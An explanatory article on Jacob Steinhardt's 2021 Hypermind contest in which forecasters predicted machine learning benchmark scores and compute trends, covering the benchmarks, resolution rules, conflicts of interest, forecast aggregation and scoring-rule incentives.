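# Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 Hypermind contest on forecasting machine learning benchmarks

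## What the contest was and why Steinhardt ran it

In Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 Hypermind contest, forecasters competed for $30,000 in prizes by predicting progress in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Steinhardt, a statistician and machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, announced the contest on 18 August 2021 in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, a post on his blog Bounded Regret. There were six questions. Four were about how well the best AI model would score on tests of competition mathematics, academic and professional exams, recognising actions in videos, and classifying images that an attacker has slightly altered. The other two were about how much computing power different countries and organisations would put into machine learning experiments. Each question had four versions, for 30 June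 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The forecasting company Hypermind ran the contest on its website under the name "Arising Intelligence", and between 60 and 70 people took part. Forecasters could enter until the end of September 2021. Steinhardt's post announcing the contest already discussed the crowd's forecasts, so some people had started before then. In the summer of 2022 Hypermind took new forecasts for the remaining years, and it closed those for 2023 on 14 August.

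### Steinhardt and Hypermind

Steinhardt works on making AI systems reliable and keeping them in line with human values. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds his research, lists forecasting developments in machine learning among his subjects in its profile *Jacob Steinhardt*. According to the same profile, he had earlier worked for OpenAI and for Open Philanthropy, which funded the contest. He is now an associate professor at Berkeley and, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*, chief executive of Transluce, an AI research laboratory he co-founded. His group also had a direct interest in one of the contest's questions because it had released MATH, the set of competition mathematics problems, earlier in 2021.

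Hypermind has operated in France and the United States since 2000 and sells forecasts to think tanks, large companies and governments, its co-founder Emile Servan-Schreiber told the French AI news site ActuIA in *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*. The company keeps a panel of several hundred forecasters with good records and looks for new ones on its public prediction market, a website where people trade on the outcomes of future events. The market opened in May 2014. Servan-Schreiber (2026) explains in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* that anyone can join for free and trade with play money, and that the most successful traders share a few thousand euros in cash each year.

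Servan-Schreiber's case for asking a crowd rests partly on a piece of arithmetic known as the diversity theorem, which he credits to the social scientist Scott Page. Suppose several people estimate a number whose true value is θ. Write xᵢ for each person's estimate and c for the average of all the estimates. Then:

(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If the true value is 25 and two people guess 10 and 30, their average squared error is 125 and the variance is 100, so the crowd's guess of 20 has a squared error of only 25. If they guess 10 and 12, the variance is 1, and averaging reduces the squared error only from 197 to 196. Averaging therefore helps much more when members err in different directions than when they share a mistake. Servan-Schreiber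 goes further in the interview, suggesting that the crowd is most likely to be the best guide where experts disagree most. The theorem only partly supports this, because wide disagreement makes the crowd's error much smaller than its members' average error, but that average may be very large.

He also cited a project in which Hypermind and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked several hundred public health professionals to forecast the course of 19 infectious diseases. He told ActuIA that individual experts generally did no better than chance, while the pooled forecast beat the best individuals.

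Little of Hypermind's experience was in AI. Of the 1,141 markets from 2014 to 2026 that Servan-Schreiber analysed, 70% concerned elections and geopolitics, 21% economics and business, and 4% science, technology and health. Forecasters in those markets predicted which of a few listed outcomes would happen, whereas Steinhardt's contest required a number on a continuous scale. Hypermind's good record in those markets is therefore only indirect evidence about forecasts in the contest.

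### What a forecast consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models. The state of the art on a benchmark is the highest score anyone has reported for an eligible model by a given date. Asking what the state of the art will be on a future date turns the vague question of how fast AI is improving into one with a numerical answer that people can look up later.

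Forecasters in the contest gave a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible scores, rather than a single score. Steinhardt made the same kind of forecast in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, published in July 2022, when he predicted the state of the art on MATH for June 2023. He gave a 10% chance to a score below 55%, a 50% chance to a score below 73% and a 90% chance to a score below 90%. The median is 73%, because he thought the true score was equally likely to fall above or below it. The range from 55% to 90% is an 80% credible interval, because he gave an 80% chance that it would contain the true score. A 90% credible interval has to be wider, and usually leaves a 5% chance on each side.

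A single 90% interval that misses proves little, since such intervals should miss one time in ten. Judging calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, takes many forecasts. On Hypermind's ordinary market, a trader might pay 67 for a contract that yields 100 if some event occurs, so the price implies a probability of 67%. The market is well calibrated if about 67 of every 100 events at that price occur. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but give intervals too wide to be useful. More often, intervals are too narrow. Steinhardt (2023) remarked in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

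Paying people for probabilities is meant to correct such habits. Professional forecasters earn money for accuracy, typically under scoring rules that reward them for reporting what they believe. They start from base rates (how often similar things have happened), extend past trends, compare expert views and allow for surprises.

### What Steinhardt took from the forecasts in 2021

In 2021, Steinhardt had few numerical predictions about benchmarks to compare with his own impressions. Machine learning researchers rarely register predictions, as the blog Planned Obsolescence noted in a 2023 article that discusses the contest. The forecasts he commissioned filled some of that gap. The forecasters expected faster progress than he did in mathematics and in broad specialised knowledge, which the exam benchmark MMLU tests. In his August post, he wrote that the forecasts had led him to expect more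 AI progress over the next four years.

MATH surprised him most. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were far too hard for models, and Steinhardt had worried about that himself. The paper that introduced MATH reported that accuracy rose only slowly as models grew, and suggested that substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as larger models. People also found the problems hard. Computer science undergraduates who tried them scored between 40% and 90%, and according to an estimate in Planned Obsolescence, most college-educated adults would get well under half of them right.

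The crowd forecast 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. "This still just seems wild to me," Steinhardt wrote. He would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half the problems and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%, which the crowd's trend would reach by about 2028 if it continued. He had not written down his own distribution beforehand, so we can only guess how far the crowd's forecasts raised his expectations. In retrospect, he thought his range would have been wide, but he was not sure it would have reached 50%.

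He nevertheless sided with the crowd: "I assume the forecasters are right and not me." He wanted to know how they had arrived at their numbers, and wrote that it would help if forecasters shared more of their reasoning with each other.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who entered the contest, thought that Steinhardt deferred too much to the crowd. Steinhardt trusted its members because they were used to forecasting and had money at stake, even though he knew the subject better than most of them. Lifland replied that, as far as he could tell, anyone could enter, so the crowd's median deserved less deference than that of a selected group of experts. He was also sceptical of the MATH forecast, and predicted slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress. Neither could point to a track record on questions like these, because the first answers were still almost a year away.

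### Reasons that Steinhardt gave later

In July 2022, after the first results came in, Steinhardt also began using the contest to encourage machine learning researchers to record their own predictions. He had the impression, based only on conversations and anecdotes, that most of them expected slower progress than he did. To find out whether he was right, he invited them to register forecasts for the coming year, on Hypermind or in the comments under his post. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* he described the purpose as helping researchers become more calibrated, and showed that forecasting took little time. His group spent an hour listing considerations and looking up facts, made first forecasts, discussed them and revised them. He encouraged other research groups to do the same.

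In 2023 Steinhardt gave a further argument for writing forecasts down. The experts whose formal predictions he examined had done better than he would have expected from informal hallway remarks. He attributed some of the difference to effort, since people think harder when they make a formal prediction with even a small reward for accuracy. But experts who choose to register forecasts may also be better forecasters to begin with, and he acknowledged that his data could not separate the two explanations.

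The comparison between capabilities and safety also became more prominent in 2022. Three of the four benchmarks measure capabilities. The fourth measures robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a small fixed limit. Steinhardt treated it as a measure of safety. Including both kinds of benchmark let him compare their progress, and the first year's results made him worry that safety was falling behind. This is limited evidence about safety as a whole, because resistance to altered images is one safety property among many and the contest tested it on a single collection of small images.

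In a 2022 talk at a workshop on AI and mathematics, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt also set out to discuss what people should and should not conclude from the MATH forecasts.

### Who paid for the contest

The money came from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that counts the risks of advanced AI among its main concerns. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). Steinhardt mentioned the funding in an online discussion after another participant had searched Open Philanthropy's past AI grants for his name and for UC Berkeley and found nothing that seemed to fit. He said the funder had probably paid Hypermind directly instead of making a grant to him. He also guessed that the funding mainly affected his choice of platform. Without it he would probably have used Good Judgment, a company whose "superforecasters" have strong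 records on general questions, many about world affairs.

This account probably refers to a published contract. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records $147,180 for Hypermind in March 2021 "to support forecasts on AI development". The recipient, purpose, timing and form of payment all match. But the entry doesn't mention Steinhardt or "Arising Intelligence", and the sum is almost five times the prize money. Running a contest for four years costs more than its prizes, so the difference doesn't rule the contract out, but the contract may also have covered other forecasts.

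Open Philanthropy gave Hypermind another contract in the same month, for a different contest that is easy to confuse with Steinhardt's. The contract was worth $121,124, according to *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, an entry on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. The tournament, a collaboration with Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from the public, covered hardware and supercomputing, performance on benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. Open Philanthropy lists Luke Muehlhauser as the grant's investigator.

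The same four themes appear in ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* (2021), which announced a contest of 26 questions running from 16 February to 9 April 2021. Hypermind opened the contest simultaneously in France and the United States and offered about €6,000, or $7,000, to the best forecasters. Metaculus had started its own tournament, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the previous December, with a prize pool of $50,000.

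Servan-Schreiber wanted the 26-question contest to test whether a crowd could make credible forecasts about AI for 2023 and 2030. He thought that sceptics kept being wrong about what AI would never do, that enthusiasts usually gave dates that were far too early, and that governments needed something more reliable than either. The contest had closed four months before Steinhardt announced his own.

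## The six questions and the rules for settling them

Alex Wei, Collin Burns, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Dan Hendrycks designed the questions for Steinhardt's group. The Bounded Regret post announcing the contest divided the questions into two "geopolitical" ones about computing power and four about future capabilities.

### MATH

In one MATH problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he can pick. The answer is 7, because two yellow marbles make one pair and there are six ways to combine two different colours. Other problems are much harder, and difficulty ratings range from 1 to 5. The dataset's problems come from American school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, and cover seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus.

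Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) designed the dataset in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* to test whether a model could find a suitable technique and chain several steps together. Language models could already do many routine calculations, so testing those would have shown little. The dataset has 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing.

A model may write out its working, but it has to put its final answer inside a marker called a box. A program compares the contents of the box with the correct answer and treats equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same. The score is the percentage of problems with a correct final answer, regardless of the working.

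The best score in mid-2021 was 6.9%, achieved by a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Hendrycks and Burns's team had first trained it on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises. GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large, scored only 5.2% without that training. The team calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if accuracy kept rising with size at the rate they observed and training methods stayed the same.

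For a human comparison, the team gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and could not use calculators. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. The student who solved 8 (40%) was a doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics, although Planned Obsolescence describes all six as undergraduates. One of the two who solved 18 (90%) had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and lost marks only through arithmetic errors. These figures are rough, because only six people took the test and each problem was worth five percentage points.

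### MMLU

An easy MMLU question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the answer is 76. A professional medicine question describes a man with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel explains it. Students collected MMLU's questions from free online material, including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination.

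Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) created the test, described in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, to find out how much specialised knowledge models had absorbed from general text. The score is the percentage of correct answers on 14,079 test questions. Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%. They showed GPT-3 up to five solved examples from a subject, then a new question, and took the letter it gave the highest probability as its answer. Researchers call this few-shot testing, and it does not count as training because it does not change the model's parameters.

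Paid online workers without specialist knowledge scored 34.5%. The 89.8% figure for experts is an estimate. The team used the 95th-percentile score on the original exams where they could find it, and made an educated guess elsewhere. The estimate therefore reflects a different strong candidate in each subject, and no single person is likely to match it in all 57.

Writers on the contest give different figures for the best MMLU score in 2021, because they mean different models or conditions:

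| Score | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 43.9% | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Few-shot |
| 48.9% | UnifiedQA, 11 billion parameters | Trained on other sets of questions and answers, with no training on MMLU |
| 49.8% | None named | Eli Lifland's figure, probably 48.9% with two digits swapped |
| 53.9% | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Fine-tuned, meaning trained further on example questions |

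The contest barred models trained on MMLU questions. That probably rules out the fine-tuned GPT-3, because Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned several smaller models partly on MMLU questions outside the test set. If so, the best eligible score was 48.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 57% for June 2022 implied a rise of about eight points. Planned Obsolescence starts from 44%, which makes the expected rise 13 points.

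### Something-Something v2

In a typical clip from Something-Something v2, a hand pushes an object across a table. The model has to choose the right description from 174 templates, such as "Pushing something from left to right". The score is the percentage of clips for which its first choice is correct.

The word "something" stands for whatever object the person in the clip uses. Recognising a cup is therefore little help in finding the answer, and it is often impossible to tell from a single frame whether someone is putting an object down or picking it up. The benchmark was meant to track whether models can follow what happens over time. The best models in mid-2021 scored about 70%. When Steinhardt charted the forecasts for the four benchmarks, he approximated expert performance as 90%.

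### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The best modern models classify more than 99% of them correctly. But an attacker who knows how a model works can make tiny changes to a photograph of a frog so that the model classifies it as a truck. Models trained without any defence get almost every image wrong under such attacks.

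Suppose there are n test images. Write xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its correct class, f for the model and δ for the attacker's change. Then:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and under the usual rule the attacker may change each one in the image by at most 8 (ε = 8/255), which a person barely notices. The contest's answer for 2022, 66.6%, fits this rule, since it matches the top score under the 8/255 limit on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models. Under the other common rule, which limits the overall size of the change, the best models already exceeded 80%.

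Nobody can try every allowed change, so RobustBench runs a standard set of strong attacks and counts the images that the model still classifies correctly under all of them. A stronger attack might still fool the model on some of these images, so the measured score can be higher than the model's true robust accuracy but not lower. In mid-2021 the best model withstood the attacks on about two thirds of the images. People would do almost as well on the altered images as on the originals.

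### The two questions about computing power

One of the geopolitical questions was how much more or less computing power the largest Chinese machine learning experiment would use than the largest American one. Lifland gave the starting value as −6, meaning that the American experiment used six times as much. The other question was how much computing power the largest experiment by an organisation outside the established leaders would use.

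Researchers measure the size of an experiment by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Companies often don't publish this number, but outsiders can estimate it. For a language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. If a company keeps N or D secret as well, the estimate becomes a guess, so these questions were harder to settle than the benchmark questions. Steinhardt left both questions out when he reviewed the first year's results.

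Lifland based his forecast for the smaller organisations partly on an earlier finding that the computing power used in the largest experiments doubled every three and a half months, or grew almost elevenfold a year. He doubted this could last, because companies could not keep increasing their spending so fast.

### Which results counted for MATH and MMLU

Both questions asked for the highest score an eligible model had reached by 30 June. The result had to appear in a paper on the preprint site arXiv or at a major machine learning conference, or in an official statement by an industry laboratory, such as a blog post or press release. The laboratory did not have to release the model, and no outsider had to repeat the test.

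The exact cutoff date can matter a great deal when progress comes in jumps. Google announced a score of 50.3% on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day of the cutoff. If it had done so a day later, the rise of more than 40 points would have counted toward the following year's question. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

The rules on training data differed between MATH and MMLU. For MATH, developers could train a model in any way that did not use the test set, so they could use the 7,500 training problems. The MMLU rules excluded any model "specifically trained" on the benchmark's data. The stricter rule suits a test of what models learn from general text, since training on similar exam questions would raise the score without adding much knowledge.

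Neither rule dealt fully with test problems that were in a model's training data by accident. Many of the MATH problems were on the public website of the Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition mathematics, and the MMLU questions also came from the internet. The training data of a model trained on many web pages could have included some of them, perhaps with answers. The word "specifically" in the MMLU rule seems to allow this. The MATH rule has no such word, and a strict reading would exclude any model whose training data happened to contain a test problem. Developers who train on billions of web pages would struggle to prove that their data contained none.

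According to Inspect Evals' *MATH*, a page in a British government collection of AI tests, the original dataset disappeared from the sharing site Hugging Face in January 2025 after the company Art of Problem Solving sent a copyright notice. The last questions closed five months later. Researchers could still use other copies, and Inspect Evals switched to one.

The MATH rules also allowed "scratch space", so a model could write out intermediate steps before its answer. Within a year, this step-by-step working had become one of the main reasons for higher scores, but allowing it seemed a minor concession in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that their models did worse when they wrote a full solution first than when they answered at once, apparently because the models could not use their own working. They called closing that gap an interesting direction for research.

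In doubtful cases, Steinhardt's expert judgment settled the MATH question and a public leaderboard settled the one on MMLU.

### The result excluded in 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper on checking the reasoning of language models. The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each MATH problem and compared ways of choosing among them. The most common final answer was correct for 69.6% of the problems. The researchers also trained a second model, a verifier, on human judgments of individual steps. The solution the verifier rated highest was correct for 78.2%.

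Steinhardt accepted 69.6% as the answer for 2023 and disqualified the higher score because the researchers had used forbidden data. To give the verifier more training data, they had moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into its training set and measured accuracy on the remaining 500.

The rule was clear, and Steinhardt applied it as written. It was meant to stop models from training on the problems they would later be tested on. The verifier had not trained on the 500 problems used for the comparison, so 78.2% was arguably a fair measure of what the system could do. But forecasters had relied on a rule that barred any use of the test set, and an exception would have required someone to decide how much use was harmless.

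The score that Steinhardt accepted also came from the 500 remaining problems. With a sample of that size, chance alone gives a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.696 × 0.304 / 500) ≈ 0.04

The rules did not require a model to attempt the whole test set. A four-point margin makes little difference when forecasts miss by 40 points, but it could matter when a result is near the edge of a forecaster's interval.

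### Calculators and code

After Steinhardt published his review of the 2023 forecasts, a reader pointed out another gap in the rules. In a new paper, GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH using Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The paper appeared in August, too late for the 2023 question, but the reader asked whether such results would count in future.

Someone who had helped collect the human scores for MATH replied that they would not. The competitions ban calculators, and the students had worked by hand. On many problems, code would also make the score reflect skill at writing programs more than skill at solving problems. For example, an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can often find it by trying all 1,000 possibilities. The same person did not object to calculators for MMLU, since many of the exams it draws on allow them.

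Another reader answered that the question contained no such ban. The defender of the ban cited a comment from early 2022, but that comment was posted under a different question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which opened on Metaculus in December 2021. Forecasters had entered Steinhardt's contest months earlier and had no reason to look there. The text they saw limited training, expressly permitted scratch space, and did not mention tools.

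Steinhardt's own forecast is also evidence against the ban. In July 2022 he listed calculators among the ways MATH scores might rise over the next year, and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one if a large laboratory worked on the problem. He estimated that calculation errors lowered the best model's score by around 15 percentage points. Steinhardt would settle the question himself, and he evidently did not think then that using a calculator would disqualify a model.

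The readers also disagreed about whether the distinction between a model with tools and a model without them made sense. One argued that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a neural network could in theory contain its own calculator. Another replied that the distinction is as clear as the one between using a calculator and doing mental arithmetic, which exams already enforce. That seems right, so the designers could easily have written a ban on tools into the question in 2021. Because they didn't, the fairer reading of the rules is that tools were allowed, even if scores without them are a better measure of mathematical ability.

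### Designers and judges with a stake in the answers

Hendrycks and Burns were first and second authors on both the MATH and MMLU papers, and Steinhardt was last author on both. They knew how models could exploit the tests, which helped them write precise rules. They also had a professional interest in the benchmarks, which gain attention when forecasters follow them and become less useful when models solve them. Hendrycks maintained the MMLU leaderboard alongside the test's code, so the leaderboard wasn't independent either.

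A more direct conflict of interest arose in July 2022, when Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU. Most of the considerations behind them came from five colleagues, including Burns and Denain. Steinhardt conceded that forecasting the answer to a question he would later have to settle might look "a bit sketchy", but he expected the answer would usually be unambiguous.

The ruling to exclude the 78.2% result determined whether Steinhardt's forecast was too high or too low. With 69.6% as the answer, his median of 73% was slightly too high, and the result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. With 78.2%, he would have underestimated progress, and the result would have fallen at about the 64th percentile. Neither outcome would have reflected badly on his forecast, and the written rule gave him little discretion. A case involving a calculator would have given him much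 more. An outside judge who had made no forecast would have easily removed this conflict of interest.

### Scores that nobody published

A question about the best published score leaves out results that laboratories have kept private. One participant in the contest later wrote that they had known GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and so had not forecast on that question. OpenAI published the score, 86.4%, in March 2023, so for part of the preceding year the best published score was well below that of the best existing model.

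Other readers argued about whether the participant should have stayed out of the contest. One wanted insiders to take part because their knowledge would make the crowd's forecast more accurate. Another replied that people who promise a company secrecy break that promise if they bet on what they know, even if the forecast improves.

Published scores can also be lower than what existing models could achieve in combination. In July 2022 the best overall score on MMLU was 67.5%, from DeepMind's model Chinchilla. On the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that covered science and mathematics, Google's Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Steinhardt calculated that using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would add (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%. The combined score did not count because nobody had reported such a result.

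The designers had little choice but to rely on published scores, because they could not see unpublished ones. They narrowed the gap between published and actual performance by accepting results from models that the public could not use, so a laboratory could get credit for a score without releasing its model. A laboratory could still withhold its result until after 30 June, so forecasters had to estimate publication habits as well as technical progress.

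## How forecasts were entered, scored and paid

### Who took part

Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind and described them as professionals. The contest seems to have been open to anyone with a Hypermind account, but the company also puts clients' questions to a panel of proven forecasters it calls champions. Hypermind traces the idea of the panel to the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study that US intelligence funded and Hypermind contributed to. The project found that some members of the public forecast world events much better than others, and called the better ones superforecasters.

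Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, now uses "Superforecaster" as a trademark for forecasters drawn from the top 2% on its public website, according to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021). Entering a Hypermind contest doesn't qualify someone for the title. When Steinhardt called Lifland a superforecaster, Lifland replied that he wasn't one in the trademarked sense, although some people use the word for anyone with a good general record. In a later online discussion, someone called the whole crowd superforecasters, then changed the word to "forecasters" after another participant objected, citing the poor interface and low pay.

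The description of the forecasters as "professional" is also doubtful. Steinhardt did not report how many entrants came from Hypermind's panel, and the prizes were far too small to live on. He later said that the forecasters had not seemed especially good at AI questions, or had not tried hard enough.

The number of participants is also unclear. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 when he worked out the average prize for each benchmark, but Lifland came 70th of 146 in the ranking for 2022. The most likely explanation is that many people answered only some of the questions. If each of the six questions had 65 forecasters, the 146 people in the ranking would have answered an average of 2.7 questions each. Hypermind's disease contest with Johns Hopkins similarly had 562 participants but an average of only 92 per question, as Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) report in *Using prediction polling to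 harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*.

### Entering a distribution

Forecasters entered each distribution as a curve. Servan-Schreiber and Balick (2021), in *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables*, describe the entry form from an earlier Hypermind contest on AI in 2030, and Steinhardt's contest probably used something similar. Users controlled three features of the curve, either by typing numbers or by moving sliders:

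- the mode, which is the most likely score, where the curve peaks;
- the standard deviation, which measures how widely the curve spreads;
- the skew, which makes one side of the curve longer than the other.

Hypermind capped the standard deviation of each forecast. Lifland complained that the caps seemed arbitrary, varied from question to question, and made his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. He wanted to put more probability on extreme scores for every question. He also thought it a waste to offer prize money and then not learn how likely people really thought those scores were. Steinhardt acknowledged the problem, warning that the crowd's range of roughly 40% to 60% for MATH in 2025 might be artificially narrow.

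The cap matters most when a score could jump. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to ordinary progress on MATH, with a score around 13% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The other 10% is for a breakthrough, with a score around 45% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The combined distribution has two peaks and a standard deviation of almost 11 points, even though the forecaster is fairly sure of ordinary progress. The chance of a score above 30% is about 9%, but it falls to about 1 in 100,000 if the platform accepts only the first peak.

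Raising the cap would therefore have solved only part of the problem. A single wide curve can cover both cases, but it also puts a lot of probability on the scores between them. Metaculus let forecasters combine several curves, and Lifland wished he could do the same on Hypermind.

After the 2022 results, Lifland estimated how much difference this freedom would have made. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his own 90% interval, and thought it might have fallen inside the crowd's too. His MATH forecast was already narrower than the maximum Hypermind allowed. He would probably have given high scores more weight if he could have combined curves, but he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

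These are guesses about what he would have entered, made after he knew the answers. His tails on Metaculus were also too short on average, which suggests that the interface was only part of the cause.

### From individual forecasts to a crowd forecast

In the contest on AI in 2030, Hypermind divided the range of possible answers into hundreds of narrow bins. It added up the probability that all the forecasters had given to each bin, then rescaled the totals so that they came to 100%. The resulting curve is the average of the individual curves, and its width follows from a formula much like the diversity theorem:

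variance of the crowd's distribution = average variance of the individual distributions + variance of their means

If every forecaster enters a curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the centres of the curves vary with a standard deviation of 4, the crowd's standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5, because the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. Disagreement can thus make the crowd's forecast wider than any individual forecast. When everyone expects similar progress, disagreement adds little width, so a cap on the width of individual forecasts also caps the crowd's forecast at nearly the same width.

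For the contest on AI in 2030, Hypermind asked people to predict both the answer and the crowd's forecast, and gave extra weight to answers that proved more popular than people had predicted. The calculation ignored any probability below 5% that a forecaster assigned to a bin. Sempere (2021), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, criticised this threshold because unlikely developments in AI could be especially important.

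In the disease contest, Hypermind gave more weight to forecasters who had good records and updated often, kept only the most recent 30% of forecasts, and pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. Neither Steinhardt nor Lifland mentions Hypermind making any of these adjustments in the AI benchmark contest. Hypermind may have simply averaged the forecasts there, but it does not seem to have published how it combined them.

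Steinhardt published some of the crowd's forecasts in August 2021, more than a month before entries closed, so later entrants could see them. Anyone unsure about the MATH benchmark could have stayed close to the published numbers, which would have made the forecasts less independent.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

Steinhardt wrote that the payoffs were "close to" a proper scoring rule, but neither he nor Hypermind seems to have published the exact rule for this contest. Hypermind's other contests are an unreliable guide because the company offers clients a variety of reward schemes, according to its *Usage & Benefits*, and was experimenting with new ones in 2021.

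The closest published example is the disease contest. Each day, Hypermind recorded every participant's latest forecast. Once the answer to a question was known, it calculated the error of each daily forecast and compared it with the other participants' median error for that day. Participants gained points if their error was below the median and lost points if it was above. The errors were Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. For questions about numerical ranges, Hypermind used a version that also accounted for how far a forecast was from the correct range.

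A small example shows why squared errors reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the best MATH score next June has a 30% chance of being below 10%, a 50% chance of being between 10% and 20%, and a 20% chance of being higher. They can report these probabilities or exaggerate their confidence by reporting 10%, 80% and 10%. Write pᵢ for the probability reported for range i, and let oᵢ be 1 for the range that turns out to be correct and 0 for the others. Then:

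penalty = sum of (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

| Actual score | Forecaster's belief | Penalty if honest | Penalty if exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30% | 0.78 | 1.46 |
| 10% to 20% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Above 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| Expected penalty | | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The exaggerated forecast does very well if the middle range is correct, but its expected penalty is higher. The same holds for any other dishonest forecast. If qᵢ is the forecaster's true belief about range i, the expected penalty is:

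(1 − sum of qᵢ²) + sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The forecaster's report affects only the second term, which is zero when every pᵢ equals qᵢ and positive otherwise.

Some plausible rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, exaggerating the honest forecast above would raise its average score from 0.38 to 0.45.

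### Competing for a fixed prize

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty if forecasters want to maximize their expected score. But *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) points out that most real competitions give prizes only to the highest-ranked forecasters, so participants care about beating their rivals.

Suppose the forecaster in the example has ten rivals who share their beliefs and report them honestly, and the lowest penalty wins $100. An honest forecaster ties with the other ten and can expect about $9. One who exaggerates wins the whole prize if the middle range is correct, and so can expect $50. If several rivals exaggerate in the same way, it may be better to bet on an unlikely outcome that nobody else backed.

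Sempere and Lawsen measured this incentive by simulating a tournament of five questions in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions faced 30 others. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when forecasting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. The benefit of distorting a single forecast shrank greatly once a tournament had about ten questions, because luck on one question mattered less. Steinhardt's contest had six questions a year, few enough for the problem to arise if only the top places won money.

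Hypermind may have shared the money more widely, for example by giving everyone points equal to 2 minus their penalty and dividing the prize in proportion to those points. Forecasters could still gain slightly by misreporting their beliefs, because a given number of points earns a larger share when other people do badly. Against many honest rivals with the same beliefs, our forecaster would do best to report about 33%, 41% and 26% instead of 30%, 50% and 20%, but this would raise their expected payment by less than 1%. A rule like this would fit Steinhardt's description of the payoffs as close to proper.

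A contest can divide a fixed sum without rewarding dishonest forecasts. The organiser gives each forecaster an equal share, then adds or subtracts an amount proportional to the difference between that forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores. These differences add up to zero, as Metaculus explains for its Peer scores, so the total payout stays the same. The adjustments must be small enough that nobody ends up owing money.

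Steinhardt had wanted to know how the forecasters reached their numbers, but none of these arrangements encouraged them to share their reasoning. If a forecaster posted a useful argument, rivals could use it to improve their own scores and take a larger share of the prize. Lifland blamed the fixed prize pool for the lack of discussion on the contest's question pages, though he posted links to his own reasoning anyway.

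There is similar evidence from other platforms. Sempere and Lawsen found that half of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster said they had started commenting less because sharing was against their interests, especially when money was at stake. After a quiet first round of its tournament on AI progress, Metaculus began requiring at least three comments from each participant.

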